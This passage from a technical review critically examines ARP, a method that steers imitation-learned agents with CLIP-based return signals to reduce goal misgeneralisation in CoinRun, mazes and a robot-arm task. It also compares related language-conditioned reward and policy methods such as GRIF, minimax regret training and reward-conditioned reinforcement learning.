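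The formula printed by Kim and colleagues is missing the minus sign in its first term. Without that sign, the loss would push the opening frame away from the goal, but their text describes pulling it closer. *LIV*, by Ma and colleagues, gives the same language version of the loss with the minus sign included.

In Ma and colleagues' VIP, a frame's value measures the discounted number of steps left to the goal. With γ at 0.98, this number can reach 50, but a cosine must stay between −1 and 1, so *LIV* divides the cosine by 1 − γ. Kim and colleagues' formula doesn't include this division, so its range has room for fewer than two full steps. Their loss can still make scores rise over time, but it can't make them measure the number of steps remaining.

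The second loss uses an inverse dynamics model, which guesses what action led from one frame to the next:

L_IDM = E[ l(g(E_I(o_t), E_I(o_(t+1)), E_T(ℓ)), a*_t) ]

Here E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text networks, g is a small prediction network, and l compares its prediction with the expert's action. The network g can distinguish a jump from a step to the right only if the embeddings capture how the character moved. The colour of the sky doesn't help, so training favours features that respond to movement over those that respond to scenery.

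Neither loss can separate the coin from the wall behind it. In every demonstration, the character approaches both at once, so the VIP loss is low whether the score rises near the coin or near the wall. The inverse dynamics loss doesn't correct this, because one can usually tell which button the expert pressed without looking at the coin. Only CLIP's original training favours the coin, because it paired captions about coins with pictures of coins. The tuned version did better than the untuned one in held-out levels, so the adapters evidently didn't erase this association.

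### How little the score changes the return

In an invented episode of 100 steps where every frame scores 0.25, the return at the start is 25. The table compares this episode with three variations.

| Episode | Return at the start | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps at 0.25 | 25.00 | – |
| 100 steps, ten of them at 0.24 | 24.90 | −0.10 |
| 99 steps at 0.25 | 24.75 | −0.25 |
| 120 steps at 0.25 | 30.00 | +5.00 |

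As long as the scores are positive and vary little, the return is roughly the number of steps left multiplied by the average score. Ten steps with a slightly worse view of the goal change the return by 0.4%, while finishing one step earlier changes it by more than twice as much.

*A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) observes that a falling sequence of returns gives a Decision Transformer information about its distance to the target state, as measured by the reward. If the reward is nearly constant, that distance mostly reflects the number of steps left.

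In the graph example, every step had a reward of -1, so asking for a high return meant asking for a short path. But CLIP's scores are almost always positive, so a high return means a long episode. Setting ARP's target to the 90% quantile therefore largely tells the agent to produce an episode as long as the slower demonstrations. The target can't do much to separate good play from bad, because all the demonstrations came from an expert.

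The countdown can also be wrong in a new level. If the coin lies halfway along, an agent that started with a target of 25 may reach it with 12 or 13 left, although the remaining return was never that high next to the coin in training. If the agent gets stuck and takes 120 steps, the target falls to −5, which positive scores could not have produced in training.

Some of the information about the view survives. The policy receives four consecutive returns, and the differences between them are the three most recent scores. But the returns are divided by 1,000, so a drop in score from 0.25 to 0.24 becomes a drop from 0.00025 to 0.00024. A network can learn to amplify this difference if doing so helps it predict the expert's actions. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) found the sequence of past returns largely redundant and fed the policy only the latest one. Doing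 the same in ARP would remove the most direct way to recover a recent score.

Other ways of computing the signal would reduce the countdown. Subtracting 0.25 from every score would give the first episode in the table a return of 0 and the second a return of −0.1, so the signal would consist only of the dip. Rewarding the change in score between frames, as VIP does, would also reduce the countdown, because the total wouldn't depend on how many steps are left.

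A more elaborate correction compares what happened with what one would expect from that point. RLinf's *RECAP*, part of the documentation of a library for training robot policies, computes the advantage of a recorded step as

A_t = r_t + ... + r_(t+N−1) + γ^N·V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t)

where V is a learned estimate of the return from a given frame, and the rewards are normalised first. The method labels each step positive or negative according to its advantage, and the policy trains with these labels. If one applies the formula to the invented episode without discounting or normalisation, the ten weaker frames earn 2.4, the remaining 90 steps are worth 22.5, and the expected return was 25. The advantage is −0.1, and the countdown has cancelled out.

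### A score does not choose an action

Even a large and reliable score would not determine which action the agent should take. A fall from 0.25 to 0.20 shows that the agent's view matches the instruction less well, but not whether to turn back, jump or carry on. ARP has to learn from its demonstrations how to respond to changes in the score. In the CoinRun demonstrations, the coin is always at the far right, so the expert never runs past it and turns round. The policy therefore has no example of how to respond when the score falls because the coin is behind it.

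ARP nonetheless collected the moved coin more often than a text-conditioned policy, so the scores, or the training with them, must help. A rising score may act as an extra visual cue that the coin is near. The policy could link this cue to the movements the expert makes just before collecting a coin, and repeat them wherever a coin turns up. That would help an agent that comes across the coin on its way more than one that has to search for it.

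Return-conditioned policies have trouble using their input even when it carries more information. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several variants of the Decision Transformer on a range of requested returns, averaging 30 episodes for each. They consistently found a large gap between the requested and achieved returns. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, performance hardly changed with the requested return.

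Their remedy supplies the missing link between returns and actions. They train a Q-function, which estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. During training they raise or lower the requested return by an amount δ and check that the policy's action changes in the right direction:

sgn(δ)·(Q(s, a^δ) − Q(s, a)) ≥ 0

Here a is the action for the original request and a^δ is the action for the altered one. Training penalizes the policy if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated return. Yang and Zhang report that the resulting policies follow the requested return much more closely, and that they could make one policy run at different target speeds just by adjusting its return input. ARP has no Q-function, so its training does not check whether a different target leads to an action with a correspondingly different return.

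### Conditioning on the reward itself

A policy can also take a description of the reward as its input, in place of a return. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do this for tasks whose reward combines several measurable components, such as forward speed, posture and effort:

r_ψ(s, a) = f(ψ, c_1(s, a), ..., c_k(s, a))

The c's are the components, and ψ specifies how to combine them. While collecting experience, the agent always pursues the main objective, ψ*. The program stores each step's components separately, so it can later compute the step's reward under a different ψ.

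By default, about half of the training updates use the main objective and half use an alternative. One version creates the alternatives by multiplying the weights in ψ* by random factors between 0.25 and 4. Another uses the rewards of related tasks, so a recorded attempt at running is also used to train standing and walking. The policy and the critic both receive ψ in every update. The critic is a Q-function of the kind Yang and Zhang use. Training with the alternatives but without ψ as an input made performance significantly worse.

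After training, a user can change ψ without changing the weights. Nauman and colleagues tried this with different running speeds for a simulated cheetah, standing heights for a hopper and levels of effort for a humanoid. Their agents averaged 0.58 on these alternative objectives, compared with 0.26 for agents trained only on the main objective. The 0.58 score was close to that of agents that had also practised the alternatives and had three times as much experience. Performance declined as the requested objective moved further from the main one, because the agent had less relevant experience to learn from.

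Steering was a secondary result for Nauman and colleagues, who mainly wanted agents to learn their original task faster. Agents that also explored under the alternative rewards became easier to redirect but did worse on the original task than agents that explored under the main reward alone.

Reward-conditioned reinforcement learning and ARP have complementary weaknesses. Reward-conditioned reinforcement learning has a critic that estimates what each action is worth under each reward, which ARP never learns. But ψ, like an encoded sentence, stays the same throughout an episode, so the policy has to infer from its observations whether it is making progress. The user also has to express a goal through components that the program can measure. It is easy to request a faster run this way, but requesting the blue gem would require a component that measures progress towards it. ARP accepts any sentence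 that CLIP can score, although its policy may not respond usefully to the score.

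## Held-out tests of the score-following agent

Kim and colleagues tested ARP in six held-out settings, five in games and one with a simulated robot arm. ARP beat the baseline in all six when it used a tuned CLIP. It is less clear how much of that advantage came from the meaning of the written instruction.

| Test | What differs from training | Baseline | ARP, frozen CLIP | ARP, tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
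| CoinRun | The coin is in a random place | * | 63.32% | 72.36% |
| Maze I | The cheese is in a random place | * | * | 36.13% |
| Maze II | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem replace the yellow diagonal line | * | * | 40.95% |
| Blue gem | A blue gem in a random place replaces the coin, with a new sentence | 63.99% | 77.05% | 79.06% |
| Maze III | As Maze II, plus a red straight line and a new sentence | 21.21% | 33.33% | 38.38% |
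| Cup | The cup is in an unused part of the table | 20.37% | About the same | 50.93% |

An asterisk marks a score that Kim and colleagues plotted without printing the number. In all three of those games, ARP scored above the baseline with frozen CLIP and higher still with tuned CLIP.

The baseline in the games is InstructRL, a text-conditioned policy. It uses the same transformer and pre-trained image encoder as ARP, but receives the encoded instruction instead of the return. The comparison isolates this difference fairly well, although ARP also uses a second pre-trained model, CLIP, and an extra loss for predicting returns.

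### How to read the scores

The cup results are plain success rates. The game results are expert-normalised scores:

score = agent's success rate / expert's success rate

For the held-out tests, Kim and colleagues trained a second expert on the test version of each game, for example on CoinRun with coins in random places. An agent's score is its success rate divided by this expert's, to account for hard levels. If the agent succeeds in 35% of levels and the expert in 70%, the agent scores 50%. Each game score is the average of three training runs, and each cup score is the average of four.

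Kim and colleagues don't print the experts' own success rates, but these can be estimated from the printed scores and their standard deviations. An average over three runs of 100 episodes must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point, and few expert rates convert both the scores and the standard deviations into results that are possible under this constraint. The best-fitting rates are 99.5% for CoinRun with either the coin or the gem, about 74% for Maze I, 70% for Maze II and 66% for Maze III. If these estimates are right, a CoinRun score is nearly equal to the raw success rate, while the best Maze III score, 38.38%, means the agent reached the right object in about 25% of the mazes.

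With 300 episodes per agent, chance alone would often produce a gap of 3 or 4 percentage points between two equally good agents. Differences between training runs add to this variation.

### Moved coins and blue gems

The CoinRun test levels have new layouts and backgrounds as well as new coin positions. Tuning CLIP raised ARP's score by 9 points on these levels but made almost no difference on the training levels, where ARP scored 89.58% with frozen CLIP and 90.28% with tuned CLIP.

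An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, in 55.50% of levels in the 2023 follow-up *CoinRun*. Kim and colleagues don't report this rate for their own levels, where it may differ somewhat because it depends on the level settings and on how long the agent survives. If 55.50% is roughly right, ARP with frozen CLIP collected about 17% of the coins that such an agent would have missed, and ARP with tuned CLIP about 37%. This is a real improvement, but smaller than a score of 72.36% makes it look.

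For the blue-gem test, Kim and colleagues kept the policy trained on coins and changed the sentence to "The goal is to collect the blue gem." A new sentence can put CLIP's scores on a different scale than in training. This could have disrupted the policy, but evidently not enough to matter.

Oddly, ARP did better with the new object than with the old one. With frozen CLIP, it scored 77.05% on gems and 63.32% on coins. Perhaps a blue gem is easier for CLIP or the policy's own image encoder to distinguish from the scenery, but Kim and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

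Each of these levels contains only one thing to collect, so an agent that goes towards any collectible object will do well whatever the sentence says. InstructRL, which had never received a sentence about gems, scored 63.99%. ARP's lead of 13 to 15 points is too large to be due to chance. Showing that the sentence caused it would require running the same levels with the old coin sentence, or putting a coin and a gem in each level and changing only the sentence. Kim and colleagues report neither experiment.

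### Lines, gems and cheese

The mazes come closer to testing a choice between objects. In Maze II, the instruction is "Navigate a maze to collect the line", so the red line is the correct target at test time. In Langosco and colleagues' version of this test, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent overwhelmingly preferred the yellow gem. Maze III adds a red straight line, and the instruction is to collect the red diagonal one, so neither colour nor the word "line" is enough to identify the target.

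ARP's scores in Maze III seem to show some real ability to pick out the described object. Its two versions scored 33.33% and 38.38%, while InstructRL scored 21.21%. An agent that always headed for one of the three objects at random would score 33.33% if it had the expert's skill at finding its way and touching a wrong object ended the episode. ARP is less skilled than the expert. With tuned CLIP it scored 64.18% on the Maze II training levels, and a random choice at that level of skill would give about 21%. However, Kim and colleagues don't say whether touching a wrong object ends the episode. If it doesn't, an agent could collect the right one after trying the others.

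The training data for Maze III is also somewhat uncertain. Kim and colleagues' paper describes training on the yellow line alone, but the table in their released code lists a training environment with the red line and the yellow gem, where a policy could have learned to prefer the line before the test. The same page offers one set of demonstrations for both Maze II and Maze III, which fits the paper's account, so the table may contain a mistake.

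Even the better maze scores are low. By the estimates above, ARP with tuned CLIP reached the cheese in about 27% of Maze I test levels and the line in about 29% of Maze II test levels. Experts trained on the same kinds of levels succeeded in 74% and 70%, respectively.

### A reward model that never learned the words

Kim and colleagues tested whether CLIP's pre-training mattered by replacing CLIP with a smaller image-text model trained from scratch on only the demonstrations, with the same two losses as the tuned CLIP. All of a game's demonstrations have the same sentence, so this model could not learn what "cheese" or "line" refers to. It could still learn to give higher scores to frames that come later in an expert's episode.

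| Game | Training levels, tuned CLIP | Training levels, from scratch | Test levels, tuned CLIP | Test levels, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 90.28% | 77.08% | 72.36% | 62.48% |
| Maze I | 75.47% | 18.87% | 36.13% | 32.52% |
| Maze II | 64.18% | 22.51% | 40.95% | 37.62% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that pre-training is crucial. This is clearly right for the training levels, but on the maze test levels the gaps are under 4 points. If the estimated expert rates are correct, those gaps amount to 80 successes against 72 in Maze I and 86 against 79 in Maze II, out of 300 episodes each, and could easily be due to chance.

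In both mazes, the agents with the model trained from scratch also scored higher on the test levels than on the training levels. Different experts can't explain this, because an expert-normalised score is never lower than the raw success rate. In Maze I the agents succeeded in at most 18.87% of training levels and an estimated 24% of test levels. Moving the cheese out of the corner sometimes puts it near the agent, where even an agent that is bad at mazes may find it. The higher score in Maze II is harder to explain, since the line was in a random place during training too. In both mazes, an agent that could barely solve the levels it had trained on still got about a third of the expert's score. ARP's scores of 36.13% and 40.95% are not much higher, so they give little evidence that the agent understood the instruction.

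CoinRun gives better evidence for pre-training, because the tuned CLIP beat the model trained from scratch by 10 points on the test levels. But the model trained from scratch did almost as well there as untuned CLIP, 62.48% against 63.32%. A score unrelated to the meaning of "coin" can apparently help about as much as one from an untuned model pre-trained on many captioned pictures of coins. The best results needed both CLIP's pre-training and tuning on the game.

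The adapters' training data came from the same simulator as the tests, with the same CoinRun characters, platforms and drawing style. The adapters' benefit may therefore not carry over to a game that looks different.

### An irrelevant sentence

Kim and colleagues also generated rewards from a sentence about the venue of the 2023 NeurIPS conference. Performance fell substantially in CoinRun, Maze I and Maze II, on both training and test levels.

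A policy can solve the training levels by copying the expert and ignoring the return, so the fall on those levels under a bad score shows that it uses the score. The result also answers part of the worry that ARP's return is mostly a countdown of the remaining steps, since the conference sentence produces a countdown too. However, that sentence's scores may vary with the scenery and make the countdown less regular.

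An agent can depend on the score without taking its goal from the sentence. A useless sentence turns one of the policy's inputs into noise, which could harm performance in many ways. A stronger control would use a sentence that names the competing goal, such as "The goal is to reach the wall at the end." If the agent then ran past the coin more often, the sentence would be determining its goal.

### Which parts of the training matter

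Without the return-prediction loss, ARP scored 56.32% on the CoinRun test levels with frozen CLIP and 56.28% with tuned CLIP, close to the 55.50% scored by an agent that cannot see the coin. These policies still scored above 90% on the training levels. They received the same returns as the full version, but the better reward model, tuned CLIP, did not raise their test scores. With the prediction loss, test scores rose to 63.32% with frozen CLIP and 72.36% with tuned CLIP. Kim and colleagues take this to mean, probably correctly, that the loss makes the policy attend to the return.

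The weight of the loss, however, hardly affects the test score, which stayed between 71.69% and 73.37% with tuned CLIP as the weight varied from 0.001 to 1. This is puzzling because the returns have already been divided by 1,000, so the loss is tiny to begin with. Yet a thousandth of it seems to have the full effect, while removing it lowers the test score by about 15 points. At a weight of 1, the policy with tuned CLIP did worse on the training levels, scoring 81.25%.

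In the same experiment, the test score with frozen CLIP and a weight of 0.001 or 0.1 had a standard deviation of about 10 points across the three training runs, compared with 2 at the chosen weight of 0.01. The small spread in the main results may be partly luck.

The two losses for tuning CLIP each helped in CoinRun:

| Losses used for tuning | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.58% | 63.32% |
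| Inverse dynamics only | 89.24% | 67.34% |
| VIP only | 90.28% | 70.35% |
| Both | 90.28% | 72.36% |

The two losses add 4 and 7 points separately and 9 points together, so their benefits overlap. Kim and colleagues call the effect synergistic, but that would require a combined gain of more than 11 points.

An earlier workshop version of Kim and colleagues' paper introduced measures of reward quality and reported that agents generalised better as quality improved. The later paper plots scores from example episodes. These scores rise as the agent approaches the goal in both training and test levels, and in the mazes they rise more steeply after tuning. This is direct evidence that the score can follow a moved object. However, Kim and colleagues describe the score only as the agent approaches the goal, not when it runs past the coin.

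They also compared the transformer's internal representations in the last ten steps of successful and failed episodes, using ten CoinRun test levels. They matched each step in one episode to the most similar step in another, then matched that step back to the first episode. A step counted as consistent if the return match was within one step of it. Between successful episodes in different levels, 22.66% of steps were consistent for InstructRL and 29.07% for ARP with tuned CLIP. Between a success and a failure in the same level, where lower is better, the rates were 35.09% for InstructRL and 5.65% for ARP.

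These percentages are hard to interpret. With ten steps in each episode, matching steps at random would give 28%. The rate can't fall below 10%, because the two most similar steps always lead back to each other. The 5.65% must therefore come from a somewhat different calculation from the one the paper describes, perhaps one that searched more than ten steps.

### The cup in an unused part of the table

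For the robot test, the cup appeared somewhere in 80% of the table's area during training and in the remaining 20% at test time. Kim and colleagues measured success over 500 episodes. The baseline, MV-MWM, is a world model that learns from the same camera views but receives no text or return. ARP with frozen CLIP did no better than this baseline on either part of the table. With tuned CLIP, success on the part not used in training rose from 20.37% to 50.93%.

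This is ARP's largest gain, but it shows little about following instructions, because the robot has only one task and one sentence, which asks for the red cup. The test is still useful for measuring whether a skill extends to new positions. Kim and colleagues suggest that frozen CLIP failed here because grasping requires finer control than the games do. The gain depended on tuning with the robot's own demonstrations. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the test with an irrelevant sentence or with a reward model trained from scratch, so we cannot tell whether the word "cup" contributed anything.

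### Sentences compared with goal images

A goal image, which is a picture of the finished state, gives an agent more information than a sentence does. In a maze, for example, it shows where the cheese is. Kim and colleagues built two agents that receive a goal image from the test level. One is a version of InstructRL that takes the image as an additional input at every step. The other works like ARP, but calculates its reward from the distance between CLIP's embeddings of the current frame and the goal image.

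In CoinRun, Maze I and Maze II, ARP with frozen CLIP did about as well as the second of these agents and better than the first. Kim and colleagues see this as a reason to use sentences, since nobody can photograph the finished state of a task in a place the agent has never been. A less welcome explanation is that a picture showing exactly where the cheese is loses most of its advantage because ARP and the second agent both reduce the goal to one number per frame before it reaches the policy. If so, a more detailed description of the goal would not help much without a different way of passing it to the policy.

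### Wrong goal or missing skill?

Kim and colleagues conclude that ARP mitigates goal misgeneralisation. Their strongest evidence comes from CoinRun, where tuning CLIP improved performance on the levels with moved coins but left it unchanged on the training levels, so the gain did not come simply from playing the training levels better.

But a success rate doesn't show why the other attempts failed. In their CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues separately counted how often an agent died or got stuck and how often it missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Kim and colleagues report only how often the agent reached its goal. An agent that fails in Maze I may have gone to the old corner or got lost on its way to the cheese.

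Every held-out game test also combines new layouts and backgrounds with a moved or altered object. Without a test on new levels with the coin in its usual place, one can't say how much of the drop from 90.28% to 72.36% comes from the unfamiliar surroundings. One of the tuning losses was meant to make CLIP less sensitive to scenery, so part of the improvement from tuning may come from better handling of new backgrounds.

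### Untested changes and stated limits

The six tests cover new layouts, backgrounds and object positions, along with some new colours and shapes. Two also use a new instruction, but always together with a new object. No test uses a reworded version of the old instruction, such as "grab the coin", or a different kind of task, such as avoiding the coin. Kim and colleagues did not move a trained policy to another game or try a different camera angle or robot arm. All the tests took place in simulation.

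The researchers acknowledge that CLIP cannot reward a task in which success depends on what happened earlier, because it scores one frame at a time. They propose scoring short videos against the sentence instead. They also describe their tasks as relatively simple, because each has a single condition for success, and suggest using language models to help with more complex ones.

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) addresses longer tasks. It divides each demonstration into subtasks and gives each one its own text instruction, so the reward can depend on which stage the robot has reached. This requires extra labelling. Hand-written code marked the divisions for one set of simulated tasks, and people marked them for a furniture-assembly benchmark.

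### No independent retest

No published work appears to have replicated ARP or repeated its held-out tests. Replicating the game experiments would take fairly little work, since Kim and colleagues have released their code, demonstrations and trained experts. The release does not cover the robot experiment.

Most related research has gone in other directions. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), for example, uses rewards based on camera images and a written goal to train new agents, not to steer agents that are already trained. It compares ways of computing these rewards, and its baselines include CLIP's plain cosine similarity and a version of CLIP adapted to Minecraft.

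Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) return to the mouse and the cheese in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, but change how the agent trains. They note that training does not always find the best policy, and may settle for one whose average return is within some margin ε of the highest possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in a share of training levels no larger than ε, a policy that always goes to the corner can still fall within that margin. They prove that this can happen whenever the training levels come from a fixed mixture.

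Their alternative has an adversary choose the levels. It looks for those with the highest regret:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. A policy that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels from the same family. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on a fixed mixture, but did not always prevent it.

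The guarantee requires a simulator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct in them. ARP needs neither, because it learns only from demonstrations in which the cheese and the corner coincide. When designers have both, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' approach addresses the cause of the problem more directly. ARP would be most useful when they don't, as with a fixed collection of robot recordings.

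*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how agents generalise across objects, using mazes with four shapes in three colours and, in some cases, a second object that has no effect on the reward. Its agents learn from a game reward, not from image-text scores. The mazes would still suit an experiment missing from ARP's evaluation, in which two objects share a maze and only the written instruction changes between attempts.

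## Agents trained on many described goals

ARP needs a new CLIP score for every frame. An alternative is to train one policy on many described goals, using the image-text model only before deployment. A user can then give the policy a new description, and the agent acts on it without scoring camera images.

Training on many goals also forces the policy to use the instruction. If the same blocks sometimes come with "red on yellow" and sometimes with "yellow on red", the policy can't infer the goal from the scene alone, as it could in most of Lian and colleagues' tasks.

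### What an object is and where it belongs

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, trained simulated robots using only camera images and goal sentences, without demonstrations, goal images or object positions from the simulator. Their first reward was the dot product of CLIP's embeddings of the camera image and the goal sentence. It worked for balancing a double pendulum but not for goals about position. When the goal was a yellow object close to a blue one, the score rose as the objects approached each other, then dropped in the frame where they were closest. Agents trained on this reward failed at pushing, stacking and placing.

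CLIP could still tell which object was which. Mahmoudieh and colleagues therefore used it only to find the objects, and wrote simple rules for their arrangement:

1. Give CLIP a picture of the scene and a noun phrase such as "red block". A technique called Grad-CAM makes a heat map of the parts of the picture that most affect the match. The hottest pixel serves as the block's location.
2. Compare the locations. The first object is to the left of the second if x_1 < x_2. It is on top if it is slightly higher and |x_1 − x_2| is below a threshold. Relations in depth, such as "behind", need a second camera.
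3. Turn the result into a caption, and repeat for many pictures with the arm and blocks in random places.
4. Train a new image-text model on these pictures and captions, using CLIP's contrastive objective.

The reward is 1 if the goal sentence fits the current frame better than a list of other sentences does, and 0 otherwise. On one pushing, one stacking and one placing task, agents trained with this reward did as well as agents whose reward used the true object positions. The method requires the designer to know in advance which noun phrases people will use.

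Each of these agents could do only one task. To combine them, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained 18 policies, recorded 50 episodes of each, and trained a single policy to copy them. This policy receives the camera image and CLIP's embedding of the sentence describing the task. The 18 tasks covered three relations (left of, right of and on top of) and every ordered pair of red, green and yellow blocks. Another 18 tasks, held out for testing, paired each colour with a blue block, which had not appeared in the combined policy's training images or sentences.

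The table gives the average number of steps, out of 100, that the blocks spent in the requested arrangement. In the last two columns, the blocks' starting positions varied twice as much as in training.

| What the policy receives | Training tasks | Blue-block tasks | Training tasks, wider starts | Blue-block tasks, wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 17.91 | 14.82 | 14.81 | 10.79 |
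| Image and task number | 26.71 | 17.20 | 17.03 | 11.74 |
| Image and sentence | 29.89 | 22.41 | 21.14 | 15.69 |

The policy trained on task numbers had no number for a new task, so the researchers gave it the number of the training task with the most similar sentence. For a request to put blue to the right of yellow, it received the number for "red to the right of yellow". The policy that received the sentence did clearly better on the blue-block tasks, so it was doing more than looking up the nearest familiar instruction. But a policy with no instruction scored two thirds as much by moving blocks into arrangements that were sometimes right. Compared with no instruction, the sentence added 12 steps on the training tasks and about 8 on the new ones. Only the colour was new in these tests, and the relations and the form of the sentences were familiar.

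If the deployed policy puts the blue block beside the yellow one instead of on top, it has to detect the mistake from the image alone. The reward model could still run during deployment because it needs only images and text, but this policy has no input for the reward model's score.

### Rewards in a playhouse and on a phone

Baumli and colleagues trained one text-conditioned policy on many goals from the start, instead of separate policies, using their thresholded caption comparison as the only reward. In their first environment, Playhouse, the agent sees a computer-generated home in first person and has to find an object, lift it, or put it near another object. In the second, the agent swipes and taps on a simulated Android phone to open an app. One set of goals covers ten common apps, such as Gmail and Calculator, and a harder set adds fifty less familiar ones.

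During training, the researchers also tracked the true reward, which the agent never received. The true reward on held-out goals rose with the CLIP-based reward. A steady gap remained between them because CLIP sometimes scored frames incorrectly, but within the training budget the true reward never fell while the CLIP-based reward kept rising.

Baumli and colleagues compared CLIP models of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings. They measured precision, the share of rewards that the agent deserved, and recall, the share of real successes that earned a reward. Larger models gave a better trade-off between the two, and agents trained with them earned more true reward on held-out goals. A designer can therefore compare reward models on recordings before using them for reinforcement learning.

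The wording of the reward's caption also mattered. Besides preferring descriptions to commands on the phone, the researchers found that more specific captions, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", helped. A designer has to find a good template only once, before training, but someone steering an agent with a running score might have to find good wording for each new goal.

On the other hand, the policy learns the reward model's errors. If CLIP confuses two toys, the policy learns to fetch the wrong one, and a better version of CLIP won't help unless the policy is retrained. The agent also loses its signal to stop. Each training episode ended as soon as the score passed the threshold, so an agent that has opened the calculator has had no practice at what to do next.

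### Giving text to an agent trained on goal images

Labeling robot recordings with instructions takes human work, but the last frame of every recording can serve as a goal image without any labeling. If a sentence and a picture of the same goal had the same embedding, one could train a policy on goal images and then give it sentences instead.

Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, tried a version of this with 7,000 robot recordings that had instructions and 47,000 that didn't. Their method, GRIF, matches each instruction to a change in the scene. A picture of a pan in the middle of a table fits "move the pan to the left" if the pan started on the right, and "move the pan to the right" if it started on the left. GRIF therefore computes one embedding from both the start image s_0 and the goal image g, and trains it to have a high cosine similarity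 with the embedding of the matching instruction.

CLIP's image network accepts only one image. Myers and colleagues copied the weights W of its first layer and halved them, so that the layer computes

½(W·s_0 + W·g)

This keeps the layer's output largely compatible with the rest of the network. It also means that swapping the start and the goal makes no difference at first, so the network has to learn the direction of the change from the 7,000 labelled recordings. Half of each training batch is recordings in stored order, which groups many examples from the same scene. Otherwise the model could match instructions to images just by checking which objects are visible.

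The policy then trains on all the recordings using the image-pair embedding, and also on the labelled ones using the text embedding. At deployment, it needs only the sentence.

Myers and colleagues tested GRIF on a real robot arm in toy kitchens, using 15 instructions that were not in the training data. They counted an attempt as a failure if the robot grasped and moved an object other than the one named. Adding up the results for each instruction gives 103 successes in 130 attempts. The best of four alternatives succeeded in 52, and a policy trained only on the labelled recordings, without goal images, succeeded in none.

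This is much better evidence of following instructions than ARP's tests provide. Eight of the instructions used the same scene, which contained a knife, a pepper, a towel and a pot, so the robot could not work out its task from the scene. The researchers also removed parts of the method and repeated these eight tasks:

| Version | Successes in 80 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full GRIF | 59 |
| Without the unlabelled recordings | 38 |
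| Goal image only, without the start image | 33 |
| Without the matching of sentences to changes | 33 |
| Without CLIP's pre-training | 6 |

Matching sentences to goal images alone succeeds 33 times in the per-task results from Myers and colleagues, although they write that it fails almost completely. The version without CLIP is the one that does. Leaving out the start image still greatly reduces the number of successes.

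GRIF acts for 60 steps on one fixed embedding without checking its progress, and a person judges the outcome. GRIF also can't represent an instruction about manner, such as "pour the water slowly", because a slow pour and a fast one have the same start and end.

### How far a sentence is from its picture

Hamm (2026), in *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, a master's thesis from Aachen, tested how a policy trained only on goal images responds to a goal given as a sentence. The simulated scene contained a robot arm, a drawer, a small block and a large cylinder. The policy received both the camera image and the goal as CLIP embeddings.

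The policy learns from a critic that estimates how likely the arm is to reach a goal g after action a in state s. Training teaches the critic to give high values to frames that came later in the same recording and low values to frames from other recordings. With perfect training, its output would be

f(s, a, g) = ln( p(g | s, a) / p(g) )

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of reaching g from here and p(g) is how common g is overall. Unlike CLIP's score, this value depends on the action, so the policy can learn which actions lead towards the goal.

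Two policies trained this way succeeded 76% and 70% of the time across five tasks when given a goal image, and 25% and 34% of the time when given a sentence instead. Hamm takes this as a sign that CLIP can serve as a shared space for images and text. Some of the successes with sentences may have had little to do with the sentence, though, since a policy that often closes drawers will sometimes do so by chance when that is the instruction.

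The drop has a geometric explanation. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions. This does no harm when one only ranks scores, but here the policy takes the embedding as input and has never received one from the text region. In Hamm's measurements with full sentences, the cosine between a goal image and its own sentence averaged 0.32, while the cosine between sentences for different goals averaged 0.90. For unit-length embeddings, replacing an image with its own sentence therefore moves the policy's input by about 1.17, while changing from one sentence to another moves it by only about 0.45.

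CLIP picked the right sentence for each picture about as often as chance, so the separation between text and image embeddings isn't the only problem. If the separation were a constant shift, it would add the same amount to every sentence's score, and CLIP could still pick the right one. The simulator's graphics look little like internet photographs, and many of the goals depend on positions such as front left or back right.

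Training on text helped. The two policies reached 45% and 52% with one sentence for the whole task, and both reached about 58% with a separate sentence for each skill. An earlier method that uses raw goal images scored 76%. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Hamm picked the best version of each policy using the same five tasks.

Tuning CLIP on the simulator's images didn't help. It raised the share of pictures matched to the right sentence from 1–2% to 14%, but the best resulting policy succeeded only 42% of the time. A better match between pictures and text therefore does not guarantee better control, although tuning had clearly improved ARP.

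In one of Hamm's tasks, the arm had to push the cylinder and then open the drawer. The agent had no running check on its progress, and in four of ten attempts it pushed correctly but then left the drawer alone, although it could operate drawers reliably as a separate task. In another five it reached the goal, but the simulator's stricter test counted a failure. Hamm proposes using object positions from the simulator to check the result after each step, and repeating the drawer instruction if the drawer is still closed. CLIP's score would be a poor substitute for those positions because it matched these pictures to sentences so badly.

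### Matching instructions to policy weights

CLIP's training method can also connect instructions to policies without any images. Gautam and Diddigi (2025), in *CLIP-RL*, train a separate policy for each of several instructions, then train embeddings so that each instruction lies close to the weights of its own policy. For a new instruction, they compute its similarity d_i to each old one and average the old policies' weights w_i:

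w_new = Σ d_i·w_i / Σ d_i

The result is only a starting point for more training, so this isn't steering. The aim is to avoid being misled by similar wording when choosing where to start. For example, if the environment groups objects by colour, the policy for the red box is a better starting point for "go to the red cone" than the policy for "go to the blue cone", even though the two cone instructions sound alike.

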